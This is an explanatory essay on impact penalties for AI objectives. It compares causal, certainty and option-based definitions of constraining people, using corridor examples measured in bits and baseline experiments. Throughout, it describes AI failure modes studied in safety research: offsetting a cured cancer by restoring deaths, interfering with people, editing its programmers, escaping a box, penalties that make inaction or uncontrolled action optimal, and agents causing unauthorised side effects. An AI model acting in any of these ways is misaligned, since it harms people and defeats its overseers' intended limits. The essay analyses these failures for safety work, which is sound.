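# Defining constraint on humans for AI objectives: causal effect, certainty of outcomes and restriction of choice

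## What it means to constrain people as little as possible

An AI system's objective is the quantity it tries to maximize. Most objectives describe a job, such as moving parcels or keeping spam out of an inbox. Some proposals in AI safety research add a requirement that the system constrain people as little as possible while doing the job. This requirement is appealing mainly because it seems to need no theory of what people want. But someone still has to define "constraining" in terms a machine can compute, and several reasonable definitions give different answers in ordinary situations.

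"Constraint" here means whatever an AI does to people that its objective requires it to minimise. This could be any effect on a person, only effects that make people less certain of getting what they choose, or only effects that take options away.

### Why leave human values out of it

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) begins with three goals that look harmless, which are making paperclips, filtering the spam in an account and curing one person's cancer. A weak system will pursue these more or less as its designers meant. A very powerful one could satisfy the spam goal by shutting down the internet, and the cancer goal by killing the patient along with the tumour. The usual fix is to add safety clauses to the instruction, starting with a ban on killing anyone. A more powerful system can affect more things, so the instruction needs more clauses. The paper's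 example soon has to cover imprisonment, lost happiness and the feeling of having a free will, with no obvious place to stop.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that this difficulty is general, and that outside the laboratory there is very little chance of stating human objectives completely and correctly. Eckersley makes a more pessimistic argument in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, based on impossibility theorems from ethics that apply when several objectives matter at once and none reduces to the others. In his view, these theorems appear to rule out a satisfactory formal definition of a good outcome. If he is right, a longer list of clauses will not help, because no list could be both complete and consistent with what people believe about ethics.

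Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, also choose not to have the AI learn what people want by watching them. People's goals change, their behaviour does not reveal which goals they have, and predictions about them stay uncertain. The robot in their theory holds no beliefs about anyone's actual goals. It uses a model of how a person would act if they had a given goal, and a model of which events can follow from which, to work out how many different goals the person could reach. Heitzig and Potham propose, only as a working hypothesis, that an AI that doesn't know what people want could still be both safe and useful.

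Similar ideas have come up in online forums. The post *alignment and freedom* imagines an AI that redesigns a neighbourhood's traffic. If the AI values the residents' property rights as well as efficient transport, it will limit its plans where they intrude on those rights, and its designers need not infer what each resident prefers. The post presents this as simpler and less prone to error than inferring values. Another post, *Freedom Is All We Need*, observes that hardly anyone could list their own values accurately. It proposes scoring how free each person feels from 0 to 1 and having the AI maximise the total. Feelings are a poor target for a powerful optimiser, though, because drugs or a brain implant might raise the score more easily than real freedom would, a possibility the post itself raises. The definitions examined from here on concern what happens to people and what they can do,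 not how free they feel.

Alexander Turner, who has developed several such penalties, writes in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that constraints, like reward functions, are difficult to specify. The case for specifying a constraint therefore has to be that it is easier than specifying human values. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of proposals for AI that changes the world as little as possible, describes the hope as finding an objective that is relatively easy compared with the full range of human values.

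The designer still has to make some judgements about what matters. Naiff and Goel repeat a thought experiment in which an AI notices that its work has very slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will shift the planets' orbits in a billion years. If impact were measured by displaced mass, killing every human would be trivial by comparison. A penalty on constraining people avoids this particular absurdity because it counts effects on people, not planets, but choosing to count those effects is a judgement about what matters.

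### Task score minus penalty

Armstrong and Levinstein give the general form of such an objective in one line:

U = u − μR

Here u is the task score, which rises as the AI does its job better. R is the impact penalty, which rises with the AI's effect on the world or, in the versions that matter here, on people. The weight μ sets how much task score each unit of penalty cancels. The AI chooses the course of action that makes U largest.

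Suppose a robot delivers linen along a corridor that people also use, and that its task score runs from 0 to 1. A fast delivery scores 1 but incurs a penalty of 1, because the robot blocks everybody's way. A slow delivery scores 0.8 with a penalty of 0.1. If the penalty's weight, μ, is 0.1, the fast delivery has the higher overall score, 0.9 to 0.79. If μ is 0.5, the slow delivery does, 0.75 to 0.5. Changing the weight can therefore change which delivery the robot chooses, and a very large weight will stop it from delivering at all.

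Armstrong and Levinstein also want u, the task score, to have an upper limit that the AI can come close to without much difficulty, while R has no upper limit. If the robot earned a further point for each sheet it delivered, then for any fixed penalty, some number of sheets would outweigh it, and the robot would block the corridor permanently to deliver them. With an upper limit on u, the robot soon has little left to gain by continuing.

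Other penalties have the same form. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* describes an agent that maximised its task reward minus a scaled penalty for changes in how much of a second, arbitrary reward it could expect to collect. That penalty concerned the agent's own abilities, not people. The formula allows either kind, so its effect depends on the penalty chosen as R. The LessWrong topic page *Impact Regularization* gives the example of an AI that gets more reward for crossing a room sooner, and so sprints and leaves a huge mess behind it. A penalty on mess would slow it down, but a penalty on constraining people would do nothing if the room were empty and nobody ever came back to it.

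To compute R, the AI also needs a baseline, which is a course of events to compare its own action with, and a model that predicts what each course of action would lead to. Armstrong and Levinstein use as their baseline the world in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on. Naiff and Goel divide the subject into the baseline, the measure of impact and the world model. The three definitions of constraint below all concern the measure of impact. For now, the baseline can be the simplest one available, a corridor without the robot.

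### Three definitions

Here are the candidates, in a sentence each:

- Causal effect: an AI constrains a person whenever anything that happens to the person would have gone differently without the AI.
- Lost certainty: an AI constrains a person whenever it leaves them less sure that what they choose is what they get.
- Removed options: an AI constrains a person whenever some outcome that they could have brought about by their own choice is no longer open to them.

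The causal definition is the first one people think of. The article *low impact* on Arbital, a wiki with many articles on AI alignment, treats minimising the number of variables you causally affect as the obvious starting point. It immediately raises the objection that every act affects something, since even a twitching thumb sends minute gravitational ripples to the other side of the galaxy. *Godseed* (Özkural, 2014) applies the idea to other agents. Its "prime directive" has an AI seek probabilistic independence between itself and the causal surroundings of any other intelligent agent. Roughly, knowing what the AI did should tell you nothing about what happened around the other agent. Özkural adds that an AI with no other motive would be "quite embarrassed in company", and proposes supplementing the rule with social instincts.

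A passage in Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Free to Optimize* relies on something close to the lost-certainty definition. The essay is about how a much stronger agent might help weaker ones without spoiling their lives. One danger he describes is help so strong that a good outcome no longer depends on the person's own choices, even though the person may get everything they could wish for.

A restriction in the everyday sense is a removed option, such as a door you can no longer go through. This is the easiest of the three notions to picture, but it is easy to measure wrongly, as the numbers below will show.

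### Two meanings of certainty

"Certainty of outcomes" is an ambiguous phrase, and the ambiguity can turn an objective upside down.

People have one kind of certainty, outcome certainty, when their choices lead where they expect, as when they press a switch and the lamp comes on. The more outcome certainty people have, the more they can do. Yudkowsky has this kind of certainty in mind when he suggests, in *Free to Optimize*, that a good way to help people might be to give them a world whose rules are stable and understandable enough for them to shape their own futures.

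In the other sense, an onlooker is certain because few things can happen. Anyone can predict that every inmate of a prison will be at breakfast at seven in the morning, because the inmates lack alternatives. Armstrong and Levinstein rely on this sense in one of their suggestions for detecting a dangerous AI. With no AI, or a low-impact one, we would expect probability to be spread across many possible future worlds. A powerful, unconstrained AI is likely to optimise the future heavily, concentrating probability on the few worlds that suit its goal. The opposite of this kind of certainty is the spread of outcomes, meaning how varied the outcomes are overall, whether the variety comes from choice or chance.

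If a designer asks an AI to protect certainty, and measures it by how well an observer can predict events, the AI has an incentive to lock doors, because people with fewer options are easier to predict. Asking it to protect the spread of outcomes would do nothing to discourage chaos. Distinguishing certainty from the spread of outcomes takes some information theory.

### Four rooms, measured in bits

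A person walks down the corridor each morning and picks one of four rooms, all equally often. Without the robot, they always arrive in the room they picked. Let A be the room that the person chooses and S the room in which they end up. (A is the person's choice. What the robot does comes in only through its effect on the connection between A and S.)

Entropy measures uncertainty about a variable. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty that a question with two equally likely answers resolves. For the room in which the person ends up, the formula is

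H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

where p(s) is the probability of ending up in room s and the sum runs over the rooms. With four rooms at a probability of ¼ each, every term contributes ¼ × 2, and the total is 2 bits. Two yes-or-no questions do indeed find the person: is it one of the two rooms on the left, and if so (or if not), is it the nearer of the pair? If the person always ended up in the same room, H(S) would be 0. This is the spread of outcomes in numerical form.

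The conditional entropy H(S|A) is the uncertainty about the final room that remains once you know what the person chose. Outcome certainty is high when H(S|A) is low. It is calculated by finding the entropy of the final room for each choice, then averaging these values, weighted by how often the person makes each choice. In the undisturbed corridor, the choice determines the final room, so H(S|A) is 0.

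Subtract one from the other and you have the mutual information between choice and outcome:

I(A;S) = H(S) − H(S|A)

This is the part of the variety in outcomes that the person's choice accounts for. In the undisturbed corridor, it is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. Heitzig and Potham's proposed measure of human power also gives 2 bits here. In their theory, a person who can reach any one of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power, so doubling the number of such goals adds one bit.

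Now bring in the robot, in four different ways.

In case A, the robot stores its linen in two of the rooms and locks them. The person knows which rooms are locked and is equally likely to pick either of the other two. H(S) falls to 1 bit and H(S|A) stays at 0, so the mutual information is 1 bit. The person has half as many rooms to choose from, but is just as sure as before of getting the one they choose.

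The conditional entropy H(S|A) measures how reliably a choice leads to a particular result, whether or not the person is pleased with that result. If someone who wanted to enter a locked room tried the locked doors and stayed in the corridor each time, the corridor would be another perfectly predictable outcome, and H(S|A) would still be 0.

Case B. The robot shuffles the signs on the doors before every visit. Whichever sign the person follows, they land in each of the four rooms with equal probability. H(S) is 2 bits, the same as without the robot. But H(S|A) is now 2 bits as well, and the mutual information is 0. The person's choice makes no difference to where they end up. Heitzig and Potham build an objection to this sort of thing into their measure by requiring that a person who can choose between two certain outcomes have more power than one who can choose between two coin tosses. (The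 reshuffling matters. After a single shuffle the person could learn the new layout and be back at 2 bits within a few days.)

Case C. The robot merely shares the corridor. Now and then it is in the way, and the person ducks through the wrong door. Nine times in ten they reach the room they chose; otherwise they land in one of the other three, each with a probability of 1/30. For any given choice the entropy is

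0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 3 × (1/30) × log₂ 30 ≈ 0.14 + 0.49 = 0.63 bits

Mishaps are spread evenly across the rooms, so H(S) remains 2 bits and the mutual information is 1.37 bits. A failure rate of one in ten therefore removes nearly a third of the original 2 bits. Part of this loss comes from not knowing where a mishap will lead. If the person always landed in the next room along, H(S|A) would be 0.47 bits instead of 0.63.

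In case D, the robot recommends a room without locking any doors or blocking the person. The person takes the advice 97% of the time and picks each of the other rooms 1% of the time. They always arrive where they choose, so H(S|A) is 0, but H(S) and the mutual information both drop to 0.24 bits. By either measure, the person looks far worse off than in case A, where two doors were locked.

Yet this person could walk into any of the four rooms tomorrow, although their choices have become less varied. We can show this by calculating the highest mutual information possible under any pattern of choices. This maximum is still 2 bits in case D, compared with 1 in case A, 0 in case B and 1.37 in case C. Researchers call it "empowerment", and some have proposed it as an objective for AI. We can't use an entropy formula to decide whether a recommendation that nearly everyone follows should count as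 a constraint, because that is a question about advice and persuasion.

### What counts in each case

All four cases are constraints under the causal definition, including the one where the robot only uses a corridor and the one where it only gives advice. A careless implementation could still miss cases B and C, because people end up in each room 25% of the time, just as they would without the robot. A penalty that compared only these overall frequencies would be zero in both cases, even though in case B the robot has stopped people's choices from affecting which room they reach. To detect this effect, the penalty has to compare what each choice leads to with and without the robot.

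Under the lost-certainty definition, only those two cases count as constraint. The adviser does not constrain anyone, and neither does the robot that locks half the rooms, as long as the remaining doors work reliably.

Counting removed options requires first defining an option. If an option is an outcome that the person could bring about by their own choice, then case B removes all four, because no choice makes any room more likely than another. All four survive in case C, though somewhat less reliably, and case D leaves them untouched. Measuring the spread of outcomes instead, on the reasoning that fewer options mean less variety, gives the same answer for the locked rooms and the shared corridor. It gives the opposite answer in the other two cases, treating the robot that gives advice as restricting choice and the robot that shuffles the signs as leaving it intact.

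| Case | Overall distribution over rooms | Causal effect | Lost certainty (uncertainty left once the choice is known) | Removed options (rooms the person can bring about) | Spread of outcomes as a stand-in for options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Locks two rooms | Changed: two rooms at 50% each | Constraint | No constraint (0 bits) | Constraint (2 of 4 remain) | Constraint (falls to 1 bit) |
| B. Shuffles the signs | Unchanged: 25% each | Constraint | Constraint (2 bits) | Constraint (none remains) | No constraint (stays at 2 bits) |
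| C. Shares the corridor | Unchanged: 25% each | Constraint | Constraint (0.63 bits) | No constraint (4 remain, less reliably) | No constraint (stays at 2 bits) |
| D. Recommends a room | Changed: one room at 97%, the others at 1% | Constraint | No constraint (0 bits) | No constraint (4 remain) | Constraint (falls to 0.24 bits) |

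## Counting any causal effect as a constraint

On the strictest of the three definitions, an AI constrains people whenever it changes their lives, for better or worse. A robot that holds a door open for someone constrains them, as does one that blocks it. This definition may appeal to designers who distrust lists of harms, because it covers every effect, including harms that a list might miss. To apply it, an AI has to compare the world as it will be with the world as it would have been. Armstrong and Levinstein describe in some detail how an AI might make this comparison.

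### A switch that might have failed

In their construction, the signal that turns the AI on travels along a wire and passes through something noisy, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of interrupting it. X is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X ("not X") is the event that it fails. The AI must work out what the world would be like given ¬X, so ¬X has to be possible, because probabilities conditional on an impossible event are undefined. The designers can make the chance of failure as small as they like, since its size doesn't affect what would follow from a failure.

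The AI then compares two probability distributions over future worlds, P(world | X) and P(world | ¬X). The impact penalty R is some measure of the distance between them, and it is weighed against a task score with an upper limit. Armstrong and Levinstein also put the AI in a sealed box to hide whether it is running, rather than to contain it, so that people's reactions to that fact don't add to its impact.

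Atom by atom, the two worlds differ everywhere and for ever, so somebody has to decide which differences count. One suggestion is to describe the world by a huge number of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotation of Jupiter's moon Io and closing prices in Shanghai. Two worlds with the same readings count as the same world. If V stands for a complete set of readings, the penalty is

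R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

where the maximum runs over all possible sets of readings. Armstrong and Levinstein expect to need millions of variables, if not billions, in the hope that an AI could not gain much power without disturbing some of them. Designers would have to leave out any variable too closely tied to the switch. The AI's own electricity use would give it away at once, but a whole county's might not.

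They also suggest measuring how much it helps to know X, the fact that the AI is on. For each goal in a large collection, they compare the expected outcome given X and some facts from another large collection with the expected outcome given ¬X and the same facts. The penalty is the largest gap. Learning that the AI is on changes the prospects of nearly every goal if it is about to take over the world, but hardly matters if it is about to make a few paperclips.

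Another of their measures is detectability. A Londoner of the nineteenth century who left no trace in any record probably had little effect on the present. So imagine an ideal reasoner, fifty years from now, who receives randomly chosen pieces of data and tries to tell whether the AI was ever on. The measure is the fraction of all the data needed before one answer fits ten times better than the other. (A low-impact AI makes this fraction large. The paper's formula uses the fraction itself as R, which would reward an AI for leaving traces, so a working penalty would have to rise as the fraction falls.)

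Chaos complicates any such comparison. In one example from the paper, an AI makes breakfast on election day for a capricious voter, who votes for Alice partly because the AI serves apricots instead of biscuits. The election is so close that this vote decides it. Armstrong and Levinstein don't want to call this high impact, since many trivial things could have swung the result. They count only differences that someone could predict from X, and before the vote Alice's chances look about the same with either breakfast. Armstrong's earlier post *The mathematics of reduced impact* proposes estimating each probability with the AI and without it, and only then subtracting. An AI that estimated the difference directly would know that it was going to shift some hurricane somewhere, and would count that as a large impact even without knowing where.

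### Which differences show up

In the corridor, the result depends heavily on which variables the designers choose. Suppose they record only the room in which the person ends up. When the robot locks two rooms, two probabilities rise from 25% to 50% and the other two fall to zero, so R is 0.25. When it shuffles the signs or gets in the way, R is 0 because the overall frequencies stay the same. When it recommends a room, R is 0.72, so the robot that gives advice receives the largest penalty.

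Recording the person's choice together with the final room corrects the zeros. Without the robot, each of the four matching pairs (such as choosing the first room and reaching it) has a probability of 25%, and mismatches never happen. With the signs shuffled, each of the sixteen possible pairs has a probability of 6.25%.

| Case | R from the final room alone | R from choice and final room together |
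|---|---|---|
| A. Locks two rooms | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B. Shuffles the signs | 0 | 0.19 |
| C. Shares the corridor | 0 | 0.03 |
| D. Recommends a room | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The adviser still comes out worst by a wide margin. The correction works only if someone thought to record choices and the AI can observe them separately from what happens next.

Taking the maximum also causes problems when there are many variables. If twenty people each choose independently among four rooms in their own corridor, there are 4²⁰ equally likely combinations of final rooms, about a trillion. A robot that locks two rooms in every corridor reduces this to 2²⁰, about a million. No single combination changes in probability by more than about one in a million, so the formula penalizes locking forty doors far less than locking two. Armstrong and Levinstein allow for softer versions of the maximum. Half the sum of all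 the differences would be 0.5 for one corridor and 0.999999 for twenty, which at least puts them in the right order. But this measure can't go above 1, so after the twentieth corridor the robot could lock any number of additional doors with almost no added penalty.

### What to compare with

¬X is only one possible baseline. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) separated the choice of baseline from the choice of distance measure and tested combinations of the two in grid worlds, small simulations where an agent moves one square at a time. Each of the three baselines they compared fails in its own way.

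The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as the AI found it. In the corridor, that might be six in the morning with all four rooms empty. As soon as somebody walks into a room, the world departs from the baseline, and the robot can lower its penalty by turning them back. Krakovna and colleagues call this behaviour interference, and they tested for it with a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant, where a dish travels towards a hungry person who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent only has to get to a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it touches the dish. Under two of the three distance measures, the agent took the sushi off the belt. An agent with no penalty left the dish alone most of the time.

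If the baseline is a world in which the AI never acts, the person eats the sushi there too, so the AI has no incentive to interfere. This baseline causes problems when the task is to change something. In another of the tests, a vase on the belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward of 50 for taking it off. The agent then keeps accumulating penalties because the vase would have broken in the baseline world. Under nearly every penalty that counted the rescue as an effect, the agent put the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward, which is called offsetting. The Arbital article *low impact* describes a grimmer case, in which an AI cures cancer, calculates that fewer people are dying than would have died without it, and restores the annual death rate by other means. Naiff and Goel point out that reversals become more harmful with time, because people will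 have made decisions that depend on the change.

The AI can instead compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, taking its earlier actions as given. It rescues the vase and incurs the penalty once. After that, the vase stays intact by default, so the AI has no effect left to offset. In the 2018 tests, this baseline produced neither interference nor offsetting, and *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) still adopts it for much the same reasons.

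Comparing an AI's actions with doing nothing further works badly when the AI has already set a process going. Krakovna gives an example in a forum post, *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020). A car accelerates along a straight road towards a red light, where a pedestrian is crossing. The AI predicts that the car will hit the pedestrian if it does nothing further, so it incurs a penalty for accelerating. From then on, the collision is the default outcome. Driving through the light adds nothing to the penalty, while braking would probably add to it because it changes that outcome. The 2018 paper describes a related problem. On a winding road, a driver who does nothing crashes, so an AI driver that is measured against doing nothing has no reason to avoid spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway.

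Krakovna's preferred solution is to return to a baseline in which the AI never acted, and to reward the AI for every moment the vase is intact rather than once for rescuing it. The AI would then lose the reward if it put the vase back. This protects only the benefits that someone wrote into the task. For the cancer cure, the designers would have to reward the patients' survival, and then whatever the patients go on to do with the extra years.

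A baseline can also be a level of performance that an AI can beat or fall short of. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) uses the world without any AI as this kind of baseline. A cancer cure then counts as a gain, so there is nothing to offset. But this requires a measure of better and worse, which the impact penalty was meant to avoid.

### The future-task experiments

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) formally defined interference. Its agent received the ordinary task reward plus an extra reward for remaining able to carry out possible later tasks, each of which was to bring the world into a particular state. The extra reward discourages breaking a vase, for example, because that would rule out every later task that needs the vase.

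An agent has an incentive to interfere if, with the task reward set to zero and only the extra reward left, it could earn more by some course of action than by following the default (such as doing nothing). The paper's smallest example has two states, which we can think of as the sushi uneaten and the sushi eaten. If the agent does nothing, the sushi gets eaten, which can't be reversed. If the agent holds on to the dish, both states remain possible. When each step of delay makes a reward worth 1% less, the agent gains by holding on unless the later task that needs eaten sushi is at least a hundred times as probable as the one that needs it uneaten.

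Krakovna and colleagues addressed this by adding an imaginary second agent that has followed the default from the start. The real agent gets credit for a later task only if both agents could complete it, and the credit is based on the slower agent's time. Once the diner has eaten the sushi in the imaginary world, tasks that need the sushi earn nothing, so the real agent has no reason to snatch it. They prove that, with this change, no course of action earns more of the extra reward than the default does in worlds without chance.

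The experimental results matched the proof. The real agent interfered with the sushi once per episode without the imaginary agent and never with it. In a version that estimated the values with a small neural network, the real agent interfered an average of 0.64 times per episode without the imaginary agent and 0.05 times with it. In the tests for side effects, the approximate agent did equally well with or without the imaginary one.

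Chance makes it harder to identify what an agent has caused. In one of the paper's examples, a person walks into a room where an agent is standing, and one time in ten the person knocks over a vase. The agent should not interfere on those occasions, and should not break the vase itself on the other nine. It can't work out from an average over all ten which kind of occasion it is facing. In a simulation, a programmer can rerun the same random numbers without the agent's action and see whether the vase still breaks. Krakovna and colleagues did not see how to do this outside a simulation.

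The incentive exists, and a baseline can remove it, at least in a toy restaurant with one customer and a ready-made "do nothing" action. Computing the baseline for a real corridor is harder. Schimpf and Fluri, in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, object that errors accumulate when an AI has to simulate its own absence from the very beginning. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues more broadly that impact measures need fully observable surroundings, which confines them to relatively simple environments such as grid worlds.

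### Why doing nothing scores best

Even with a perfect baseline, the definition would prevent an AI from talking to people, trading with them or helping them, because each of these changes someone's life from what it would have been. If the robot mentions that the third room is cold, the person might go to the second instead, meet a colleague there and agree to take on a project. A robot that buys linen leaves less for the next customer, and one that carries someone's heavy bag changes when that person gets home.

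Armstrong and Levinstein recognise the problem. They write that people might report and discuss the mere fact that an AI had done something, and that this could influence economic policy, philosophy and the future development of AI. In that case there may be no safe setting for μ, the weight on the penalty, and the AI would have to either do nothing or have a large impact.

Suppose that R is 0 for doing nothing and 1, its maximum, for every other action, and that the task score runs from 0 to 1. With any weight above 1, doing nothing is the best choice. If the weight is low enough for some action to be worthwhile, the AI picks the action with the highest task score, however destructive, because all actions incur the same penalty. Even if designers lowered the weight gradually as a precaution, the AI would do nothing for a long time and then act as though it had no penalty. A small instance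 of this occurred in the 2018 sushi test, where one distance measure appeared to avoid interference, but only because the penalty was at its maximum whatever the agent did.

The Arbital article adds that an AI might lose its caution only after training. With a crude model of the world, it might find few causal links between its actions and everything else, and behave carefully throughout training. If it later learned enough physics to realise that every action affects everything, every action would get the same penalty. It could then steer the air into a hurricane where that was useful, at no greater penalty than for any other action.

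Inaction also affects people. One commenter on *The mathematics of reduced impact* observes that an AI which refuses to answer or turns itself off still affects its makers, who will probably build another AI with different restrictions. To get a lower penalty than inaction offers, an AI can try to control people. The Arbital article describes a hypothetical AI that edits its programmers so that they do exactly what they would have done if it had taken no action. In that case, a penalty on affecting people would have led the AI to constrain them about as severely as possible.

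The definition can also be too lenient. Suppose two robots work in the corridor, and each would lock all the doors if the other did not. Each can correctly calculate that the doors would have been locked anyway, so neither has any effect by its own reckoning, and the person is shut out all the same. (The Arbital article credits Armstrong with noticing this problem.)

### Counting only predictable effects

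Commenters on *The mathematics of reduced impact* argue at length about whether coarse variables and predictable effects can make reduced impact workable. One imagines asking an AI a yes-or-no question in mathematics. The answer makes the questioner sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI realises this, breaks out of its box and destroys Florida in the most hurricane-like way it can.

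The reply is that a sneeze doesn't change the probability of a hurricane, even if it ends up causing one. Similarly, if you bet on whether a million coin tosses will produce an odd number of heads, turning over one coin reverses the result, but the probability is 50% either way until someone looks at the others. With enough randomness in the weather, the AI's predictions with and without the sneeze are practically the same, so the penalty is close to zero.

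This deals with the sneeze, but not with another example from the same thread, in which the AI foresees that its "yes" will complete a proof that leads to new physics and then to a new way of producing energy. An answer's effects on the weather can't be distinguished from noise, but its effects on people who understand it and act on it often can, and those are the effects that matter in conversation, trade and help.

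Another objection is that a capable AI might use enormous power to push the measured variables back towards their expected values. Armstrong proposes choosing variables too chaotic for the AI to steer, and penalising the largest deviation at any moment so that correcting it later doesn't reduce the penalty. This is a reasonable defence against a takeover if the variables are good enough. But it doesn't help an AI take part in anything, because its fallback when it can't keep deviations small enough is to output nothing.

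### Ignoring small effects

If only effects above some threshold counted as constraints, the robot could say good morning. But small effects add up, and Armstrong and Levinstein themselves warn that a series of low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. A threshold also excludes large benefits along with large harms. Schimpf and Fluri criticize the leading methods for this, since none of them distinguishes good large effects from bad ones.

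Two papers refine the idea. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight on the penalty with one that adjusts as the AI works, and guarantees limits on how often violations occur. Designers would not have to guess μ in advance, though they would still have to define a violation. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which borrows its terms from insurance, replaces "any effect" with a contract that lists the external things that matter, including ledgers, databases, messages to third parties and legal commitments. An action counts if it changes something on the list compared with doing nothing, and if the AI can't freely undo the change by itself within agreed limits of time and cost. An email therefore counts only when the AI sends it.

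### Counting only what somebody is responsible for

In "Constraints on Freedom" (1983), the political philosopher David Miller instead argues that an obstacle makes a person unfree only if some other agent is morally responsible for it. If the wind blows a door shut and nobody had a duty to check the room, the person inside is unable to leave but not unfree. If a caretaker should have checked the room and forgot, the person is unfree, even though the caretaker did not shut the door.

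On this view, most of the robot's incidental effects don't count as constraints. For example, nobody would hold the robot responsible for whom a person happens to meet in the second room. Miller's test can also count constraints that the never-acting baseline misses. Suppose the robot's job is to unlock the rooms at seven, and one morning it stays in its cupboard. The doors would also have stayed locked if nobody had ever switched the robot on, so the penalty is zero. By Miller's test, the locked doors are a constraint if someone is responsible for them.

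Krakovna uses responsibility to defend the opposite conclusion. When a commenter on her post suggested that inaction feels different when it kills someone, she replied that such judgements aren't part of an impact measure. She wrote that if an AI is never deployed and someone dies in the meantime, the death is not the AI's responsibility. She explained that the baseline describes what happens by default, not what should happen.

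Miller's account seems closer to what people usually mean by a constraint. But an AI could apply it only if it knew who owes what to whom, and designers turned to impact penalties to avoid specifying such things. It is also unclear whether a machine can be morally responsible. If it can't, the rule would have to refer to the duties of the people who deployed it.

Counting only harm as a constraint raises a similar difficulty, because someone has to specify which outcomes are good. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) distinguishes two accounts of harm. On the causal account, a decision harms someone if it causes a harm, and on the counterfactual account, it harms them if they would have been better off without it. The paper measures both kinds against a default decision, using a variable that records whether the outcome was good.

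### Permitting some channels

To get useful work from a low-impact AI, Armstrong and Levinstein exempt one channel from the penalty, a message O that the AI sends. If the AI is off, another device sends a random message instead, so any given O could appear whether the AI is on or off. The penalty then compares the worlds with and without the AI given the same message. It therefore ignores the message's effects but still counts anything the AI does by other routes. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the message itself can be very dangerous.

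They also describe a narrower exemption, which covers a particular result. The AI picks one of a thousand stocks, and if that stock outperforms all the others, the AI's owners announce that the advice was good. With the AI off, a random pick would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to the same announcement. The penalty compares only worlds in which the announcement happens. The AI can therefore make the announcement much more likely without penalty, but what follows has to resemble what would have followed the same announcement with the AI off.

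In a third scheme, two AIs calculate where to aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. One, Alice, calculates the horizontal coordinate and cares only about worlds in which the other, Bob, is off. In those worlds the laser misses because the vertical coordinate is missing, so her answer has little impact. Bob reasons the same way about Alice, and together they hit the asteroid. The scheme fails if the AIs are robots that can move about and see each other, such as robots that share a corridor with people and one another, because each must then act as though the other were off while watching it work.

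Exempting everything that follows from completing the task would be simpler, but it would also exempt disasters. In the Arbital article's counterexample, an AI is ordered to paint all cars pink and does so with self-replicating nanomachines. People noticing their pink cars and the machines consuming the neighbourhood are both consequences of the painting. We would allow the first and forbid the second, but the obvious reason is that only the second is terrible, which is again a judgement about value.

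Exempting a channel does at least let the AI take part in something. If the corridor robot's advice is exempt, recommending a room incurs no penalty, and most people would probably accept that. But the robot could then also announce, falsely, that the other three rooms are on fire. (Path-specific objectives, which name the causal routes an AI may use to pursue its goal, are a more developed form of the same idea.)

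Recent tests of AI agents also rely on lists of permitted and forbidden effects. For each task, *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) specifies the effects that an agent must bring about, and sometimes adds "minefields", such as writing to the wrong target, which fail the task. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) forbids effects that the user did not authorise. Across 201 office tasks and 11 leading models, agents caused unauthorised side effects in 15.2% of all runs and 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate was highest for ambiguous requests, but it still averaged 8.4% on tasks where the request was clear and the trap was in how the office systems were set up.

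An agent in these tests can send a message or change a record without penalty if the task calls for it. A program can check each change against the list, so nobody has to estimate what the world would have been like without the agent. However, in *Task Success Is Not Enough* the user decides what is authorised. If the user tells an agent to book every meeting room for the week, the bookings are authorised, and the test does not count the colleagues who can no longer find a room.

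## Counting lost certainty as a constraint

Under the lost-certainty definition, a robot constrains someone only if it makes them less sure of getting what they choose. Most of what an AI does near a person doesn't affect that person's plans, so it doesn't count as a constraint. For example, if a robot says good morning to someone in a corridor, they still reach the room they were heading for.

Plans depend on this kind of certainty. When the robot shares the corridor (case C), the person reaches the chosen room nine times in ten, so someone who needs five such visits to succeed in a morning manages it only 59% of the time. Shuffled signs (case B) are worse, because they make choosing pointless even though every room stays open.

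Heitzig and Potham conclude that a robot following their theory would bind itself in advance where it could, because people plan better if they know how it will respond. For example, the robot might promise to stay out of the corridor between eight and nine. They prove that if the person is perfectly rational and the robot always takes the best action by their measure, committing is never worse than keeping options open and is nearly always better.

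### Entropy or the chance of success

One way to compute lost certainty uses the conditional entropy H(S|A), the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once you know the person's choice. The penalty is the rise that the AI causes:

R = H₁(S|A) − H₀(S|A)

The subscript 1 marks the world with the AI, and 0 marks the baseline.

The alternative starts from a goal g, such as reaching the second room. Let C(g) be the chance that a person who wants g attains it. The penalty for that goal is the fall in this chance,

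R(g) = C₀(g) − C₁(g)

and designers can average the falls over many goals or take the largest.

Heitzig and Potham use a chance of this kind, discounted for delay. C is 1 once the goal holds. Before that, it is its average value at the next step, multiplied by a number γ slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99, a room that the person is certain to reach in ten steps scores about 0.90, so making people wait also lowers the score. In one of their examples, a person wants the robot to do one of two things but gives the wrong order one time in ten. The robot can act at once, or ask for confirmation and start again if the answers conflict. By their formula, the person's score is 0.89 if the robot acts at once and 0.96 if it asks once. Asking twice gives a slightly lower score than asking once, because each question takes time and gives the person another chance to make a mistake.

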